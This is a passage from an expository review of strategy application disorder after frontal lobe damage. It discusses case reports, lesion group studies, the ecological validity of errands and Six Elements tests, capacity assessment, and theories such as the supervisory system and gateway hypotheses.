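If the measurements are sound, the two clear cases from 1991 show that some people who pass the standard tests cannot organise a set of errands. One such case is enough to refute the claim that everyone who passes can. A bad day is unlikely to explain severe difficulty on two tests as different as a desk exercise and a shopping trip. Burgess later reported other dissociations, so the conclusion no longer depends on two patients.

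These case reports can't tell us how often the mismatch occurs. Shallice and Burgess chose their patients because they showed it, and EVR is famous for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic sees 200 people with frontal injuries. Whether 10 or 100 of them have normal scores and chaotic lives, a researcher who carefully studies three of those patients will write much the same paper. *Deficits in strategy application* has been cited more than 1,700 times, according to its institutional record, but citations aren't evidence of how common the mismatch is.

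Choosing patients who have good scores but trouble at home can also exaggerate the gap between test scores and everyday performance. Scores vary from day to day, so among many mildly impaired patients a few will do unusually well when they are assessed. The study will then include some of these patients, whose scores would probably fall on a second attempt. The failures on the new tests are less open to this objection if, as seems likely, the patients were chosen because of their everyday trouble and not because of a bad result on the Six Elements Test.

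E.L. came to the researchers' attention because of his injury, which makes him a useful check on the other cases. If researchers studied only people with disorganised lives, every patient they saw with a frontal injury would have a disorganised life, and the injury would seem always to lead to one.

The cases are least informative about which damage is responsible. EVR lost tissue low in both frontal lobes. The architect's damage was on the right, and the patients of 1991 had head injuries, which tend not to be confined to one area. E.L. lost the right orbital cortex, as EVR did, and also the right frontal pole, yet he seemed to live normally. The difference might be due to his intact left hemisphere, his youth, how he recovered, or the fact that nobody reported giving him a list of errands. Separating these possibilities requires giving the same tests to a larger number of patients, selected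 for where their damage is and regardless of how they behave.

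## Group studies of which brain damage impairs the two tests

In a group study of brain damage, researchers sort patients by lesion location, give everyone the same test and compare the average scores. The most useful comparison is between patients with damage in different places, because almost any brain injury can make a person slower or more tired, and so worse at the test than healthy people. If patients with damage in one area do worse than other patients, that suggests the location of the damage matters.

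### Separate scores for each stage of the work

Burgess et al. gave the Greenwich Test to 60 patients with well-defined lesions in many parts of the brain and to 60 controls matched for age and IQ. Because of this matching, low general intelligence is unlikely to explain any difference between the groups.

Burgess et al. looked for the lesions associated with a poor score on each of the test's measures: learning the rules, remembering them after a delay, planning, following the plan, and recalling afterwards what one had done.

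| What went wrong | Where the damage was |
|---|---|
| Everything except planning | Left posterior cingulate and forceps major |
| Remembering the rules after a delay | Also around the left anterior cingulate |
| Breaking rules and failing to switch tasks | Also the inner surface and tip of the left frontal lobe (areas 8, 9 and especially 10) |
| Planning | Right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex |

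The cingulate cortex is a long strip on the inner surface of each hemisphere, and the forceps major is a bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two hemispheres at the back of the brain.

Difficulty making a plan and difficulty carrying it out were associated with damage on opposite sides of the brain. This is close to a double dissociation between groups, and it is hard to explain if planning and carrying out the plan both depend on one general ability to organise oneself.

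Patients with damage well behind the frontal lobes had the widest deficits. They had trouble remembering the rules, and someone who can't remember a rule will probably break it. A low total score on a multitasking test is therefore poor evidence of frontal damage. The patients with damage around area 10 are more like the three patients in Shallice and Burgess's 1991 study, which ruled out forgotten instructions as the cause of their failures.

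### What the three-construct model can establish

Burgess et al. also used structural equation modelling to study how the abilities behind these scores depend on one another. In this statistical method, researchers draw a diagram of the abilities they think are at work, with arrows showing which abilities influence others. Each ability, called a construct, represents what several test scores have in common and is not measured directly. The diagram implies a particular set of correlations between the scores, and the researchers check whether the real correlations are close to it.

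Their model has three constructs: retrospective memory, prospective memory and planning. The other two depend on retrospective memory, which is plausible because a person needs to remember the rules both to make a sensible plan and to act on it later.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how data could contradict such a model. Suppose retrospective memory influences prospective memory with a strength of 0.6 and planning with a strength of 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If nothing else connects prospective memory with planning, the correlation between them should be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. An observed correlation of 0.31 would fit the model, but 0.55 would count against it, because the two abilities would have to share something besides retrospective memory.

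But a good fit doesn't establish which way the arrows point. Suppose prospective memory influenced retrospective memory, which influenced planning. The implied correlation between prospective memory and planning would again be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the data could not distinguish the two diagrams. The order of events in the test gives a better reason to prefer the model of Burgess et al., since people learn the rules before they plan and plan before they act. Still, something outside the diagram, such as how alert a person was that day, could have influenced every score.

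The model also describes scores, not brain tissue. Burgess et al. used the separate comparison of lesions to link it to the brain, and only tentatively. They linked retrospective memory to the left cingulate regions, prospective memory to left areas 8, 9 and 10, and planning to the right dorsolateral cortex.

A model fitted to one sample may partly reflect that sample's peculiarities, so it needs testing on other people. Logie, Trawley and Law (2011) applied the model's predictions to healthy adults doing the Edinburgh Virtual Errands Test and examined the contributions of planning, both kinds of memory and working memory.

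### Errands after ventromedial damage

The area 10 result was surprising because the patients best known for chaotic lives and good test scores, such as EVR, have damage lower down, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Tranel and colleagues pointed out that hardly anyone had checked whether this damage impairs the Six Elements and Multiple Errands tests. Most researchers who had used the tests had not looked at anatomy, and Shallice and Burgess had described their patients' lesions only briefly. Brian Levine and colleagues had included ten patients with focal frontal lesions in their 1998 study of a modified Six Elements Test. But at least five of them had no ventromedial damage, and most of the lesion locations came from CT scans made soon after the injury.

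Tranel and colleagues therefore chose their patients by the location of their brain damage. Nine had ventromedial damage on both sides of the brain, from strokes (five) or the removal of benign tumours (four). Eight had damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex, mostly from strokes, and 17 had damage outside it. All the scans were taken at least three months after the damage, when its extent had become stable. The three groups of patients did not differ significantly on IQ, card sorting or Trail Making, and no group's average was in the impaired range, though some individuals' scores were.

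| Group | People | Six Elements tasks attempted | Total errors on errands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage | 9 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| Other prefrontal damage | 8 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| Damage outside the prefrontal cortex | 17 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| No brain damage | 20 | 4.9 | 3.4 |

On the errands, the ventromedial group made significantly more errors than the healthy group and the patients with damage outside the prefrontal cortex. They also had more task failures (errands left undone or done unsatisfactorily) than the healthy group. Group membership accounted for about 29% of the variation in total errors and 34% in task failures.

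Tranel and colleagues had predicted that ventromedial damage would impair performance on these tests and that damage elsewhere would not. But patients with other prefrontal damage also completed significantly fewer errands without error than healthy people did. The ventromedial group averaged 1.7 more errors than the other prefrontal group, but Tranel and colleagues report no significant difference between the two groups. They describe their support for the hypothesis as partial.

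The groups were too small to settle the question. By a standard power calculation, a study with groups of nine and eight has an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual significance threshold only if the groups differ by about one and a half standard deviations. It would usually miss a real difference half that size.

The groups did not differ significantly on the Six Elements Test. Ventromedial patients attempted 1.2 fewer tasks than healthy people, but with so few patients, a difference that large could plausibly arise by chance (p = 0.126). This result doesn't support the idea that the two tests are interchangeable, though it also doesn't show that the ventromedial patients performed normally on the Six Elements Test.

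Scores on the new tests had moderate correlations with card sorting and Trail Making, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. People who sorted cards badly tended to attempt fewer errands, for example. Roughly 20% to 35% of the variation on some measures overlapped with the standard tests, which leaves most of it unexplained. That is enough room for some people to pass one kind of test and fail the other, but the two kinds of test are clearly related. (The overlap was one of the reasons why Tranel and colleagues doubted that clinics should adopt the new tests.)

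Tranel and colleagues found no significant correlation between IQ or memory scores and either test. This does not necessarily contradict a model in which retrospective memory supports everything else, because the two studies measured different kinds of memory. Burgess et al. scored memory for the rules of the task itself, while Tranel and colleagues used general memory tests from a standard assessment. With 34 patients, a correlation also has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the study could have missed a modest influence of memory.

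### Plans that patients make and do not follow

*Disorders in planning and strategy application in frontal lobe lesion patients* (Gouveia, Brucki and colleagues, 2007) compared patients with left and right frontal lesions on an adapted version of the Modified Six Elements Test. According to the summary in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* (2007), the test detected a disorder in the patients with left-sided damage. They were more likely to break the rules of the task, although they planned it soundly.

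This agrees well with the Greenwich Test results, in which rule breaks and failures to switch were also associated with damage on the left. The agreement is useful because Burgess et al. had compared several scores across many regions, and such a search will produce some associations by chance. A second group of researchers, using different patients and a different test, linked the same kind of error to damage on the same side.

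There are two reasons for caution. First, the modified test's instructions supply most of the strategy, so a patient with a mild planning problem could still appear to plan well. Second, the patients with left-sided damage also did badly on verbal fluency and Trail Making, so as a group they don't show the contrast between standard and open-ended tests that defines strategy application disorder, although some of them may have shown it individually.

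Better evidence about the exact location comes from a different laboratory task, in which people had to carry out a subgoal while keeping the main goal in mind. In *Damage to the Fronto-Polar Cortex Is Associated with Impaired Multitasking*, the share of left area 10 destroyed by a lesion had a correlation of 0.94 with errors on this task. No other Brodmann area showed a significant correlation. Damage to left area 10 did not correlate significantly with errors in a dual-task condition, so the patients with the largest lesions there were not simply the worst at everything.

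The correlation of 0.94 comes from six patients, though. It is a rank correlation, which compares the order of the patients on the two measures. With six patients and no ties, 0.94 means that the two orders differ only by a swap of one pair of neighbours. Of the 720 possible orders, 12 would give a correlation at least this strong in either direction. That is a p-value of about 0.017, which is weaker evidence than the reported value of below 0.005. The researchers had also tested other areas, which made a strong correlation somewhere more likely by chance. The result supports a role for area 10, but one more patient with a large lesion and few errors would have weakened the correlation considerably.

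### A board game that separates the parts of planning

These scores don't show what goes wrong when a ventromedial patient tries to plan. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) used a game simple enough to model mathematically. In Four-in-a-Row, two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to line up four wins. Ten patients with ventromedial damage, eight with damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against computer opponents. The opponents became harder after a participant won and easier after a participant lost.

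The researchers fitted a computer model to each person's moves. The model rates a position by counting useful patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with space to extend them. When black is to move, the rating is

value = bonus for central squares + C × (black's patterns) − (white's patterns) + random noise

Each kind of pattern has its own weight, and C adjusts for the advantage of moving next. The model then looks ahead, exploring the most promising line of play first and discarding moves that look much worse than the best one. After each round of exploration, it has a fixed chance of stopping.

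This gives three summary measures. Depth is the average number of moves in the best line the model finds with that person's settings. Feature drop is the probability of overlooking a pattern on the board. Heuristic quality is how closely the person's ratings of positions match the correct values. Someone could lose the game because of shallow search, overlooked patterns or inaccurate ratings.

Ventromedial patients played worse than both other groups. Their median rating was −66, compared with 33.5 for patients with other lesions and 27.5 for healthy people. On the usual version of this scale, a player rated 100 points higher would win about 64% of the points in a long match. More damage inside the ventromedial region predicted a lower rating, but total damage did not.

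Holton and colleagues used a statistical test that compares every person in one group with every person in the other, so its results can be converted into counts of pairs. The ventromedial patients form 80 pairs with the patients who had other lesions and 300 pairs with the healthy people.

| Measure | Ventromedial patient worse than other patient | Ventromedial patient worse than healthy person |
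|---|---|---|
| Playing strength | 66 of 80 | 229 of 300 |
| Overlooking patterns | 72 of 80 | 246 of 300 |
| Depth of planning | 65 of 80 | 197 of 300 |
| Heuristic quality | 57 of 80 | 196 of 300 |

The clearest deficit is overlooking patterns, which means missing a chance to win or failing to block an opponent who is about to win. The evidence on depth is weaker, since the difference from healthy people alone was not significant (p = 0.073). Holton and colleagues conclude that ventromedial damage reduces depth, and they found no significant effect on heuristic quality. That distinction is a fine one, because the two measures gave almost exactly the same result in the comparison with healthy people (last two rows).

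Something similar might happen on errands. A shopper who overlooks that the chemist also sells stamps makes an inefficiency error, and one who overlooks an item on the list commits a task failure. Nobody has shown that the same patients do both, however, and the game differs from errands because it is a well-structured problem in Reitman's sense. It has a fixed starting position, a short list of legal moves and a definite end, and the opponent's move cues the player to act. If ventromedial patients do badly even here, lack of structure can't be the only cause of their trouble.

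The standard tests had not detected the problem. In a larger sample from the same hospital, 30 patients with ventromedial damage and 19 other patients showed no difference on Trail Making, reasoning, reading or spatial memory. The two groups averaged 76 and 81 seconds, respectively, on part B of Trail Making. Because both groups were patients, the comparison doesn't establish that either performed normally.

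These 49 patients and 20 healthy people also played a simpler game. They chose a colour and then a shape, and each colour usually led to a particular pair of shapes, so a person could plan one step ahead. The groups did equally well. But the healthy people showed no significant sign of planning ahead either, so we can't tell from this result whether ventromedial patients can plan a short way ahead.

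### Why the studies disagree about location

| Study | Patients | Usual cause of damage | Task | Damage linked to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgess et al. | 60 | Tumour | Greenwich Test | Left areas 8, 9 and 10 for rule breaks and switching; right dorsolateral for planning; left cingulate for memory |
| Tranel and colleagues | 34 | Stroke | Errands in a mall | Ventromedial on both sides, and to a lesser extent other prefrontal |
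| Holton and colleagues | 18 | Bleeding around the brain | Four-in-a-Row | Ventromedial |

Part of the disagreement is about names. Area 10 covers the tip of the frontal lobe and runs down its inner surface. Tranel and colleagues count the lower inner part of area 10 as ventromedial, along with parts of four neighbouring areas. Burgess et al. found their effect in the "medial and more polar" parts of areas 8, 9 and 10. A lesion low on the inner side of area 10 could therefore support either account. The teams still disagree about how far down the critical tissue lies, and Tranel and colleagues read the earlier results as excluding the ventromedial region.

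The causes of the damage also differ. According to Tranel and colleagues, most of the patients in the Greenwich study had tumours, many of them gliomas. A glioma grows into the tissue around it, so its edge on a scan doesn't reliably show where the brain stops working properly. Strokes leave clearer borders, but they follow the blood supply, so certain areas tend to be damaged together and researchers rarely find a patient who has lost only one of them. Head injuries make it even harder to link an impairment to one area, and they are common in the literature on the disorder.

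The ten men in the financial planning study by Goel and colleagues had varied brain damage. Eight were veterans with penetrating wounds, and two had had bleeding in or around the brain. Five of the ten had damage on the right, one on the left and four on both sides. The eight men whose lesions the researchers measured had lost an average of 43 cubic centimetres of tissue, about five times the median lesion of the ventromedial patients who played Four-in-a-Row. The comparison group was healthy, so the study can't show that the men's poor plans came from frontal damage in particular, let alone from one part of the frontal lobes.

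Both sides of the brain may need to be injured before behaviour becomes badly disorganised. All nine ventromedial patients in the errands study had damage on both sides, while Tranel and colleagues describe the other prefrontal group as having damage on the left or the right, so the two groups differed in more than the region damaged. *Neuroanatomical basis of behavioral disturbances in patients with prefrontal lesions* (2006), a study of 34 patients, found more behavioural trouble after damage on both sides, and also after damage that covered both the upper and lower parts of the inner surface. The second result makes it hard to tell which of those two parts is responsible, because the worst affected patients had lost tissue in both.

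Imaging can add further uncertainty. A CT scan on the day of an injury shows bleeding and swelling that may later disappear, and it may miss damage that an MRI scan would reveal months afterwards. Researchers then have to put each patient in a group. Holton and colleagues counted patients as ventromedial if they had any damage inside a standard map of the region, and three of their ten also had damage in the ventral striatum or higher on the brain's inner surface. Researchers can instead skip the groups and compare, at each small point in the brain, people who have damage there with people who don't. Volle, Gonen-Yaacovi and colleagues (2011), in *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory*, took this approach because scans of healthy people had shown activity in the rostral cortex and several other regions during prospective memory tasks, but activity alone doesn't show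 that a region is necessary. The point-by-point method needs many patients, however, because each comparison depends on having enough people with damage at that point.

The choice of test probably matters most. In the same patients, Tranel and colleagues found a clear ventromedial deficit on the shopping-mall errands but no significant one on the Greenwich Test, which is done at a desk. The errands involved shop assistants, money and an unfamiliar place, and the Greenwich Test involves none of these. According to the review by Schneider and Koenigs (2017), the ventromedial cortex is critical to emotion, decision-making, social behaviour and memory, so damage there could impair performance on the errands in several ways. Anderson, Barrash and colleagues (2006), in *Impairments of emotion and real-world complex behavior following childhood- or adult-onset damage*, emphasise the role of emotional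 disturbance in these patients' everyday difficulties. A person with damage around area 10 might miss the moment to switch tasks, while a person with ventromedial damage might notice it but misjudge its importance. Both would leave errands undone, so a total error score would not distinguish between them.

The evidence so far favors damage to area 10 as the cause of rule breaks and missed switches in the desk test, and damage to the ventromedial cortex as the cause of difficulty with errands in a real place. None of these studies found a significant difference between the two regions in a direct comparison. Showing such a difference would require patients with damage confined to one region or the other, all doing both tests, with separate scores for what they remembered, planned and did.

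These findings make the case of E.L., the building worker with the steel bar through his right frontal lobe, less puzzling. Burgess et al. linked rule breaks and missed switches to damage on the left, and the ventromedial patients tested at the mall had lost tissue on both sides. E.L.'s orderly working life is consistent with both findings. His normal score on the Tower of London fits less well, because the bar also damaged his right dorsolateral cortex, which Burgess et al. linked to planning.

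## Studies of whether the tests predict everyday life

A clinician who sends a patient out with a list of errands usually wants to know how that patient will manage at home. Psychologists discuss this under the name "ecological validity", which can mean either that a test resembles a real situation or that its scores predict what people do in real situations. In 1996, Franzen and Wilhelm named the first property verisimilitude and the second veridicality.

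A test can predict how people manage in everyday life without resembling it. Squeezing a handle is very unlike most of what older people do at home, yet weak grip is a fairly good warning that someone will soon need help there. The Multiple Errands Test resembles real life by design, since it consists largely of shopping, but only data can show whether it predicts anything. Burgess, Alderman and three colleagues wrote in 1998 that tests which formalise a real-world activity are "inherently ecologically valid". That is true only if ecological validity means resemblance. *Pitfalls in research on ecological validity of novel executive function tests* (2024) warns that researchers sometimes treat a test's similarity to real tasks as evidence that it predicts daily life, and don't check whether it does.

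### Whether the scores are consistent

Scores that change with the examiner or the day can't predict much. In 2002, Knight, Alderman and Burgess tried their hospital version of the errands test on 20 people with long-standing brain injuries and 20 healthy people. Agreement between raters ranged from .81 to 1.00 (perfect), depending on the measure. Internal consistency, the degree to which people who do badly on one part of a test also do badly on the others, was .77. That is respectable, but with so few people the true figure could plausibly be from about .6 to .9.

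Antoniak and colleagues had two trained raters score 14 people in a department store. The raters' agreement was .92 to .99, except on how often people used strategies. The shoppers all considered themselves healthy and were 27 years old on average. A patient who wanders between departments for half an hour may be harder to score than they were.

Two raters can agree perfectly about a shopping trip even if the shopper would do quite differently next month. The evidence that scores are stable over time is weaker, at least for the desk test. Suchy, Gereau Mora and colleagues (2024), in *Six elements test vs D-KEFS*, cite correlations of only .43 to .48 between first and second attempts at the Modified Six Elements Test, which means that less than half of the variation in scores reflects lasting differences between people. Some of the instability may come from practice, because a person who ran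 out of time on the first attempt knows what to expect on the second.

Low reliability limits how well a test can predict anything else:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the outcome measure)

Suppose the ability behind a test has a true correlation of .6 with everyday competence, and researchers measure everyday competence perfectly. A test with a reliability of .45 will show a correlation of about .40. A test with a reliability of .90 will show about .57, although the ability it measures matters no more in daily life.

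### Errands and carers' reports

Researchers usually find out how patients behave at home by asking someone who lives or works with them. The standard form is the Dysexecutive Questionnaire, which has 20 items about problems such as poor planning and distractibility. In 1998, Burgess, Alderman and colleagues compared carers' answers about neurological patients with the patients' scores on a range of tests. The reported problems fell into several groups, including one they called intentionality (roughly, trouble making plans and carrying them through), and different groups correlated with different tests. A single executive test is therefore unlikely to predict all of a patient's difficulties.

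Knight, Alderman and Burgess found a correlation of .70 between performance on the hospital errands and carers' ratings of intention problems. The highest correlation for a standard test was .47. Squaring these correlations shows that the errands share 49% of their variation with the ratings, and the standard test shares 22%.

The errands' apparently large advantage comes from only 20 patients. The 95% confidence interval runs from .37 to .87 for the errands correlation and from .03 to .76 for the standard test. How easily chance could produce the difference also depends on how closely the two tests correlate with each other. If that correlation were .5, for example, a gap this wide would appear about one time in five even if both tests predicted the ratings equally well. Another test in the same study correlated with everyday difficulties almost as strongly as the errands did, according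 to Monash Health's evidence review, *Validity of the MET* (2024).

The ratings may be biased because the raters know the diagnosis. A wife who has heard that her husband's frontal lobes are damaged may notice lapses she would have overlooked before. This would badly inflate a correlation across patients and healthy people, since every patient would get worse ratings. It matters less among patients alone, because all of them have a diagnosis, although carers may also know how severe the injury was or how the patient did on earlier tests. Carers also differ in how harshly they judge, which adds noise and would tend to lower the correlation, so the reported correlation could be too high or too low overall.

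### People who break rules and people who fail to start

The three patients described in 1991 were unusual, with high IQs and severe injuries. In *Ecological validity of a simplified version of the multiple errands shopping test*, Alderman (2003) asked whether the errands were also useful for the patients clinicians routinely see. He compared neurological patients with 46 healthy people. The patients did worse, even after he accounted for their current IQ.

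Many of the patients passed the traditional tests of frontal lobe function but failed the errands, and this pattern was strongly associated with the executive problems that others observed in their everyday lives. This is the most important validity result for strategy application disorder because it shows that the mismatch occurs in an ordinary clinical group as well as in a few selected cases. It also gives clinicians a reason to use the errands. The patients who failed only the errands were not managing well at home, which suggests that their failures were not false alarms.

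Alderman found that some patients broke rules and others failed to complete the tasks. The two patterns went with different everyday symptoms, and he concluded that memory dysfunction and problems with initiation (getting an action under way) are common and independent sources of failure. A patient with memory dysfunction might start promptly and buy most of the items, but walk in and out of shops without buying anything because he has forgotten the rule against it. A patient with initiation problems might stand near the entrance and buy nothing, even though she can recite every rule.

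If some patients show only the first pattern and others only the second, this is a double dissociation, and a single scale of severity can't describe both.

However, part of the split may arise from the test itself. Someone who attempts only two errands visits few shops and has few chances to break a rule. Counting rule breaks per errand attempted would remove some of this effect. The link with different symptoms at home is better evidence that the two patterns are real, because the layout of a shopping centre can't produce that link.

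The memory problem also makes a failed test harder to interpret. A patient who fails the errands because he forgot the rules does not have the disorder as Shallice and Burgess first described it, since they had ruled out forgotten instructions in their patients.

The patients made more errors than healthy people, and different kinds of errors. A scoring method that accounted for the kind of error detected markedly more of the patients than a plain count, which treats common and bizarre errors alike. Among the healthy people, those who asked for help more often did worse. Older participants also did worse, so an examiner who ignored age could mistake a healthy older person for a patient.

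### The argument for starting from real activities

In 2006, Burgess and colleagues used results like these to argue that psychologists should build tests from everyday activities. They called this function-led testing and contrasted it with construct-led testing, in which a researcher starts with a hypothetical process, such as working memory or inhibition, and designs a task to isolate it. A function-led researcher builds the task first and then investigates which processes it requires.

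Burgess and colleagues argued for function-led testing partly because it lets clinicians draw conclusions about a patient's life with fewer assumptions than a test like the Stroop. To draw such a conclusion from a Stroop score, a clinician has to assume that the Stroop measures inhibition, that inhibition works the same way in the kitchen as in the clinic, and that it matters for cooking. Fewer assumptions are needed after watching the patient fail to finish the shopping. They also argued that everyday behaviour depends on the interaction between a person and the surroundings, and that a task built to isolate one process removes most of those surroundings. They thought that keeping them would help theorists too, because theorists would have to explain behaviour that laboratory tasks never produce.

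Antoniak and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can attribute differences in performance to a particular process less accurately with naturalistic tasks than with laboratory ones. In their view, the Multiple Errands Test makes the effects of executive dysfunction on behaviour visible and measurable, but because of this imprecision it should not count as a measure of executive function itself.

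The errands are also considerably harder to administer. An examiner can give card sorting in any quiet room, but most versions of the errands need a list written for one particular building. Antoniak and colleagues point out that writing a new list takes time and that it is hard to make its errands as complex as the original ones. Even their standard version needs a suitable department store and about an hour per person, including consent, a short screening test and an interview afterwards. Versions for the patient's home don't need a list for a particular public building, but they still need someone to watch the patient.

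A clinic has reason to use the errands only if they add enough to the tests it already gives. Hansen and colleagues, including Deirdre Dawson, who has worked on several versions of the errands, studied 27 people with brain injuries. Standard executive tests explained between 15.2% and 42.3% of the variation in how many tasks people omitted. In 2006, Chaytor and colleagues found that traditional tests accounted for only 18% to 20% of the variation in everyday executive ability. Both results leave most of the variation unexplained, which supports the case for new tests, but part of that unexplained variation is measurement error, which no test can predict. Tranel and colleagues saw the same kind of overlap between standard tests and the errands as a reason to doubt that clinics needed the errands.

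### Three weeks of tasks at home

Suchy and colleagues tested the function-led argument directly with the Modified Six Elements Test, the only one of these tests in routine clinical use. They cite conflicting earlier results: 12 studies found that the test was related to everyday behaviour or to ratings of it, and seven found no relation (one study is on both lists). The median sample was about 47 people. If the true correlation were .3, a study of that size would detect it only about half the time, so a modest real effect would produce roughly this kind of mixed result.

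In their own study, Suchy and colleagues tested 93 people aged 60 to 85, all living independently and most highly educated. Each person took the Modified Six Elements Test and four standard timed tests from a battery called the D-KEFS: Trail Making, verbal fluency, design fluency (drawing as many different patterns as possible) and a version of the Stroop. The researchers averaged the four timed scores into one.

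The researchers measured everyday competence in three ways. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their independence. In the laboratory, they did short timed tasks such as finding a telephone number, making change and reading the instructions on a medicine bottle. Then, six days a week for three weeks, they did a small job at home, such as paying a bill or cancelling a doctor's appointment. They had to do each job within a set period that changed daily, such as between 9 and 11 in the morning. They reported by email, telephone or post as instructed, and earned points for accuracy and for being on time. The home scores did not depend on anyone's ratings, so knowledge of a participant's diagnosis could not affect them.

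| Everyday measure | Correlation with Modified Six Elements Test | Correlation with D-KEFS average |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at home | .22 | .38 |
| Timed tasks in the laboratory | .12 (not significant) | .51 |
| Questionnaire | .12 (not significant) | .27 |

(The table gives the size of each correlation and leaves out its sign.)

The standard tests did better than the Modified Six Elements Test on every measure. They explained a further 12% of the variation in the home jobs beyond what that test explained, while it added nothing significant to them. The individual standard tests still predicted the outcomes in nine of 12 comparisons, so the advantage did not depend on averaging four tests into one score.

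These results seriously challenge the assumption that a lifelike test must predict better, but the evidence from the home jobs is weaker than it looks. The published figures imply that the two tests correlated at only about .18. A standard calculation using that correlation gives a p value of about .2 for the difference between .38 and .22, so the difference could easily be chance. The difference on the laboratory tasks is far too large to be chance. Those tasks were timed, as the D-KEFS tests were, but the D-KEFS average still predicted performance on them after Suchy and colleagues controlled for processing speed.

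Unequal reliability may account for some of the gap. In earlier work, the D-KEFS average had a retest reliability of .90, about twice that of the Modified Six Elements Test. Suchy and colleagues accept that their result may reflect this unreliability rather than what the test asks people to do. An unreliable score is a poor guide for clinicians whatever the reason for the gap, but the reason matters a good deal for the theory, because a longer or repeated version of the same test might predict everyday life better.

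The participants also limit what the study can show about brain injury. Most healthy people get nearly full marks on the Modified Six Elements Test, so it can't rank them. Suchy and colleagues attribute the test's correlation with the home jobs to two mildly impaired participants, because it lost significance without them. That overstates the change, since the rank correlation only fell from .23 to .20. But they are right that the test might perform differently in a more impaired group. The sample included no patients who passed the D-KEFS but left four of the six parts of the Modified Six Elements Test untouched.

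Performance on the home jobs was unrelated to both the laboratory tasks and the questionnaire, so the three did not measure a single "everyday functioning" that a test could predict. The home jobs were the least structured of the three measures and required the most prospective memory. They were also the only measure that the Modified Six Elements Test predicted, as one would expect if the test measures what its designers intended. Suchy and colleagues want researchers to stop using the term "ecological validity" and state which outcome a test predicts, and in which people.

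### Judging mental capacity

The difference between test performance and everyday behaviour has legal consequences when someone must decide whether a brain-injured person can manage his own affairs. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, an adult is presumed to have capacity unless there is evidence to the contrary. He lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves him unable to understand, retain, or use or weigh the relevant information, or to communicate a choice. Assessors usually judge these abilities by talking to him.

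Suppose an assessor asks a man with frontal damage how he would manage his money, bringing up the rent and then the electricity, much as an examiner hands over one test after another. The man sensibly answers that he would pay the rent first, then the electricity, and keep something back for food. On payday nobody prompts him, and he spends most of the money on a television by evening.

Clinicians call this gap between what such patients say and what they do the frontal lobe paradox. Melanie George and Sam Gilbert argued in 2018 that everyone who carries out capacity assessments needs to know about it. The man in the example understood and retained the information but could not use it when he was spending money, and an interview does not test that ability. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence published guidance the same year advising assessors to consider supplementing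 interviews with real-world observation when a person has executive dysfunction.

Observation can also mislead if the day is too orderly. Wood and Worthington describe people with head injuries who live by a fixed timetable and can't adapt when events disrupt it. Someone who visits such a man on a normal day might see him coping well, even though he might not know what to do, or might lose his temper, on a day when the bus doesn't come.

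An errands test puts a person in an unfamiliar situation without prompts, so it can reveal a problem that an interview misses. It is still weak evidence about any one person's capacity. Even if the correlation of .70 in the hospital study is accurate, carers' ratings of patients with the same errands score would vary about 71% as much as ratings of the whole group. Capacity under the Act also concerns a specific decision, and failing to buy a brown loaf has little bearing on whether someone can choose where to live. If the question is about money, letting the man handle a week's budget, with a limit on what he can lose, would be more informative. The assessor would then have to distinguish a failure to carry out his own plan from a choice that other people dislike, because the Act does not allow anyone to treat a person as lacking capacity merely because his decision is unwise.

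## Explanations of the disorder and the reminder experiments that test them

The man who spent his rent money on a television may not have thought of the rent while he was in the shop, or he may have thought of it and not cared enough to walk out. A reminder at the till would help if he had forgotten, but would probably do nothing if he didn't care. Reminder experiments are therefore useful evidence about what causes strategy application disorder. The four main explanations differ on where the problem starts.

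### Failure to reactivate a delayed intention

In 1986 Donald Norman and Tim Shallice proposed that two systems control behaviour, contention scheduling and the supervisory system. As Shallice and Cipolotti describe it, contention scheduling controls routine behaviour. Sights, sounds and thoughts activate schemas, which are learned routines such as dealing cards or adding up figures, and the person carries out the most strongly activated one. When the routine response would be wrong, the supervisory system, in the prefrontal cortex, boosts a schema that the surroundings would not have selected.

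Some patients behave as if contention scheduling were working alone. A patient might see a pack of cards and start dealing, even though the examiner has just asked for something else. Neurologists call this utilisation behaviour.

In the Six Elements Test, each sum on the page activates the routine for doing sums, and nothing on the table activates the intention to leave them. To switch on time, a person has to:

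1. decide to move on after about two and a half minutes
2. store that intention while doing the sums
3. bring it back to mind at roughly the right moment
4. boost the routine for the next task above the routine for sums.

Two of the three patients in *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* did well on a variety of standard executive tests. If their whole supervisory system had failed, they could not have boosted one routine over another and would have done badly on many of those tests. Shallice and Burgess therefore placed the failure at step 3, when nothing in the situation reminds the patient of the intention.

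A written instruction is apparently not enough of a signal. Shallice and Cipolotti report that the patients had severe difficulty even with the rules on a card in front of them. If the account is right, they needed an event, such as a bell or an examiner's voice, when they should have switched.

The study of prospective memory by Volle and colleagues tested a single intention. The 45 patients, all with focal lesions, had to press a space bar every 30 seconds while doing another task. They had a stopwatch to help them. The eight with damage in area 10 pressed it every 48 seconds on average, and the others every 32. The area 10 patients did as well as the others on control tasks that did not involve time.

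The patients had a stopwatch, so it is less likely that they misjudged how long 30 seconds lasts. They could have read the time at any point, but they had to think to look. Eight patients is a small group, though, and carrying out one intention every 30 seconds is much simpler than following a plan for six tasks.

### The gateway between surroundings and thoughts

According to the gateway hypothesis, which Burgess, Dumontheil and Gilbert set out in 2007, the same failure occurs because the rostral prefrontal cortex does not shift attention between the surroundings and the person's own thoughts when it should.

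Switching tasks once in the Six Elements Test may require several of these shifts. The person turns from the sums to the plan in their head, looks at the watch, thinks about which task to do next and then looks for the right sheet. Someone whose attention stays on their surroundings will keep doing sums, while someone whose attention stays on their own thoughts will keep thinking about the plan without doing any of the tasks.

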